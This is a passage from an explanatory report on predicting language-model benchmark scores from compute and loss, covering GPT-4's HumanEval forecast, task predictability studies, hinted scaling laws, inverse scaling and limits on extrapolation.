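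Marin's version replaces overall loss with a smoother measure for each benchmark, such as the probability the model gives to each answer option. This helps because accuracy stayed near chance below about 10^21 FLOP while the probabilities improved steadily. But the Delphi models were still too weak to show how probabilities translate into accuracy, so Marin took that relationship from other developers' models. Those models were trained on different data, which can change the relationship, as the experiments below show.

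GPT-4's forecast on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, went directly from compute to score:

−average log(pass rate) = α × compute^(−k)

Each problem has its own pass rate, and α and k are positive constants. Averaging logarithms gives hard problems more weight than an ordinary average does. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10%, its average pass rate is 50%, but the average logarithm corresponds to 30%. The equation also has no floor, so it implies that enough compute leads to a pass rate of 100%.

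OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart shows an accurate prediction for the third-easiest group, and the predictions for four of the other five were almost as accurate. GPT-4 scored lower than predicted on the easiest group, and OpenAI does not explain why. One possible cause is a small failure rate that more compute does not remove, which would show up first on easy problems because little other error remains there.

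The forecast left out the hardest problems, which limits what its success shows. A pass rate near zero is difficult to measure, so OpenAI could fit the equation only to problems that small models sometimes solved. It therefore had no forecast for the problems that GPT-4 might have newly learned to solve.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) used a similar direct method. It fitted a curve to the accuracy of models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the accuracy of held-out models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was below 3 points. The fit excluded every model that scored less than 5 points above random guessing. A broken scaling law predicted about as well overall, though its error depended more on where the fitted data ended.

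Average errors of this size can hide large misses on single tests. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) covers 66 tasks, on which scores rise, level off or fall with scale. S-curves that predict accuracy from loss had an average error of 3.56%. A neural network trained on the accuracy histories of published models had an average error of 1.99%, without assuming that every task follows the same equation.

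### How often a simple trend appears

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how common well-behaved tasks are. They reanalysed results from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained language models of different sizes on several text collections and tested them on 46 tasks. A task counted as predictable if its score lay close to a straight line after a transformation of the loss, for example

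score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this description. The other 28 fell into five groups: scores that got worse with scale, scores that changed direction, scores too noisy to fit well, scores with no trend, and scores that stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

The 39% figure is approximate. Lourie and colleagues state no numerical threshold for a close fit, so another team might sort the charts differently. Even if the 46 tasks were a random sample of all benchmarks, the 95% interval would run from 26% to 54%. The figure is also the share of tasks that fit one family of equations, which is different from the share that can be forecast. An S-curve describes a sudden rise quite well once the rise has started, and a larger test might reveal a trend in some of the noisy tasks.

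Small changes in the experiment altered the trends. To show this, the team took the ten tasks that also appear in *DataDecide* (2025), a suite of models trained on different datasets. They measured the loss of 200 of its checkpoints on C4, a collection of web text that Gadre and colleagues had also used. Three tasks behaved differently in the two studies:

| Task | Gadre and colleagues' models | *DataDecide* models | Known difference |
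|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | Score changes direction | Clean trend | Number of answer options |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Trend visible | No trend | *DataDecide* models span a narrower range of loss |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Rises | Rises, with a different shape and amount of noise | Several, including prompts |

The studies also differed in model design and question format, so the last column does not isolate a cause. For BoolQ, though, Lourie and colleagues attribute the missing trend to the narrow range. A researcher with only those models might have reported a short stretch of a longer curve as a plateau.

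The relationship between loss and task performance also depends on the text used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, models trained on C4 and on another collection, RedPajama, followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on program code, the C4 models appeared much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection appeared better. A model can be poor at predicting code and still good at everyday English, so its loss on code is a poor guide to its performance on such tasks.

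### When loss does track capability

In their 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues give a condition under which the second step is more dependable. They cite a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have about the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, settings, architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Lourie and colleagues' own check agreed, as the two normalisation designs lay on a common curve of accuracy against loss on several tasks, including easy science questions.

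This is consistent with the 39% result, because two models with equal loss can have equal scores on a task even if its curve is jagged or falling. The finding means that a developer who keeps the data fixed can compare designs by loss alone, without forecasting any score. It doesn't show how scores change at losses no model has reached, and the check used tasks that very small models can already partly do. Frontier developers also change their data often, as the previous section described, and then they can't rely on loss alone to compare designs.

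### Forecasts from scores near zero

Direct forecasts are least reliable when small models almost always fail. For example, if a model with 0.5 billion parameters gets 3 of 600 answers right and one with 1.5 billion gets 6, an S-curve through these points, with limits of 0% and 100%, predicts 7% for a model with 32 billion parameters. If the smallest model had got 1 right instead of 3, the prediction would be 60%. If it had got none right, the curve could be as steep as the fitting program allows, and the prediction would approach 100%.

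van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a real case almost this extreme. Fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on the mathematics contest AIME, an S-curve predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the error went the other way. The largest Delphi model scored 25.9%, and a curve fitted to models with at most 10^20 FLOP predicted 13 points less. Adding models with up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the miss only to 12 points.

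Their remedy is to make the test easier by degrees. In one version, the model sees the first part of a worked solution before it answers. In another, it sees the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has read the solution influences the choice of each token. The team then fits one equation to all the results:

score = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

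C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the amount of help, and σ is the standard S-curve, which rises from 0 to 1. F is a minimum score, L and A are the S-curve's lower and upper limits, and the β values set its slope and position. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test. The equation assumes that a given amount of help is worth the same increase in compute everywhere on the rising part of the curve. Results from weak models with help can then be used to estimate the slope β₁, much as results from small Hex boards were used to estimate the curve for large ones.

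With the third kind of help, models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP were enough to predict the 10^23 FLOP model's score to within 3 points. The median error across all the model families and tests was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary S-curves. The predictions for the released models used the first two kinds of help. But ordinary S-curves are a weak baseline. In the Qwen2.5 example, predicting no improvement would have missed by at most 12 points, compared with 88 for the S-curve.

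van Adrichem and colleagues also made these forecasts after the large models existed, so they could see the answers while they developed the method. On Delphi, the first two kinds of help erred in opposite directions when the extrapolation exceeded a factor of ten, and averaging them cancelled much of the error. That may not happen elsewhere. Repeated training runs mattered as well. With a single run at most compute budgets, the average error of the third method on Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

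### Curves that fall and turn back up

Some scores get worse as models grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes two examples from a 2023 study by McKenzie and colleagues. In one, Hindsight Neglect, the model must say whether a bet was worth taking, given its odds and its outcome. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5 is a bad bet even if the player wins. The prompt includes solved examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, so judging by the outcome works on all of them but fails on the test question. The other task uses algebra questions with a similarly misleading pattern. On both tasks, models started near chance and fell below it at around 10^22 FLOP.

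A model that had learned nothing would score at chance, so the larger models' below-chance scores show that they had learned to follow the misleading pattern. Extending the curve would have predicted even lower scores for still larger models, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the decline on Hindsight Neglect, and likened this to a recent finding by Wei and colleagues. Researchers call such a curve U-shaped. One plausible explanation is that medium-sized models learn the misleading pattern and larger ones also learn the intended rule. GPT-4's post-training also differed, so scale alone may not have caused the reversal.

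*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) identifies 375 cases in which a larger open vision-language model did worse than a smaller one on part of a benchmark, often on comparing several images or perceiving visual details. These cases are a minority of the paper's comparisons. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the larger model moved ahead in 101 cases, while the smaller one kept a clear lead in 96.

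Some of that recovery would have happened without any reasoning. The study selected the 375 cases because the larger model had done badly on them, and some of those results will have been partly bad luck. Repeating the test with the same prompt would have shown how much recovery to expect without reasoning. The remaining 96 cases are better evidence that some declines are not just a product of how the model answers.

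### Two ways to be wrong

Extrapolated curves have been wrong in both directions. The plain fits on Delphi missed most of a rise in GSM8K scores, and extending the falling trend on Hindsight Neglect would have missed the recovery. The Qwen2.5 forecast predicted a rise that mostly did not happen. OpenAI's forecast for the easiest HumanEval problems had the same error on a smaller scale. Forecasters therefore cannot correct their curves by always adding or always subtracting a few points.

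A developer who expects too much spends money on a disappointing model, while one who wrongly expects a plateau may train a model with an ability that nobody prepared to test. The second risk is why OpenAI considers forecasts of model performance important for safety.

Wrong forecasts of a plateau are harder to discover than wrong forecasts of a rise. A developer that expects a rise discovers the error when it trains the larger model and sees no gain. But if it expects a plateau and cancels the run, nobody learns whether the plateau was real, so the known cases probably include too few wrongly forecast plateaus. Publication may also bias the record, since a team has less reason to write about a forecast that failed. *DataDecide* notes that researchers had checked earlier prediction methods on only a few large models.

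### Dates

None of the forecasts above included a date. To predict when a capability will arrive, a forecaster has to estimate the score at each level of compute, how fast compute will grow, and how much better methods will get. The first estimate alone leaves a wide range of possible dates. The equally good fits that Mlodozeniec and Frei found differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss. That is a difference of 1.9 to 3.6 years if training compute grows fourfold a year, or 3.8 to 7.2 years if it doubles each year.

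Human forecasters can allow for new methods, but their long-range forecasts are hard to score fairly early on. Suppose a panel said in 2024 that a capability would probably arrive in 2035. By 2026, the capability may have arrived early, but no one can yet know whether it will arrive late. A tally of such forecasts in 2026 would therefore show only underestimates of progress, even if the panel was too optimistic about most other capabilities. Forecasts of a benchmark score on a fixed date avoid this problem because they can all be scored on that date.

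### How far to trust a curve

The documented cases support different limits for different targets.

| Target | Conditions | Reasonable extrapolation beyond the largest compute in the fit | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Same recipe and data, thorough tuning at every size, loss measured on the same text | About 100 times | About 1% |
| Benchmark score | Fitted models clearly above chance, same questions and harness | About 7 times | About 3 points on average, more on some tests |
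| Benchmark score, from models near chance | Worked solutions or a smoother measure available | No general limit yet | Unknown |
| Error floor or ceiling | – | None | Unknown |
| Date of a capability | – | None | Probably years |

The limit for extrapolating loss is below the 300 times that the Delphi forecast achieved, because that was one run with an unusually careful recipe. A developer can reasonably go further after a run of intermediate size has matched the curve. GPT-4's factor of 10,000 is not a sound basis for a rule because its error was not published. Keeping the data and method the same matters more than the exact multiple, since changing either can invalidate the curve however short the extrapolation.

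For scores, the limit of seven times the fitted compute is the farthest that *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* tested its method, and the method did not fail there. GPT-4's HumanEval forecast and the hinted forecast for Delphi both covered a factor of about 1,000, but the GPT-4 forecast left out the hardest problems and the Delphi forecast came after the result. Registered forecasts on several complete benchmarks, at 10 and 100 times the fitted compute, would show whether the limit of seven is too cautious.
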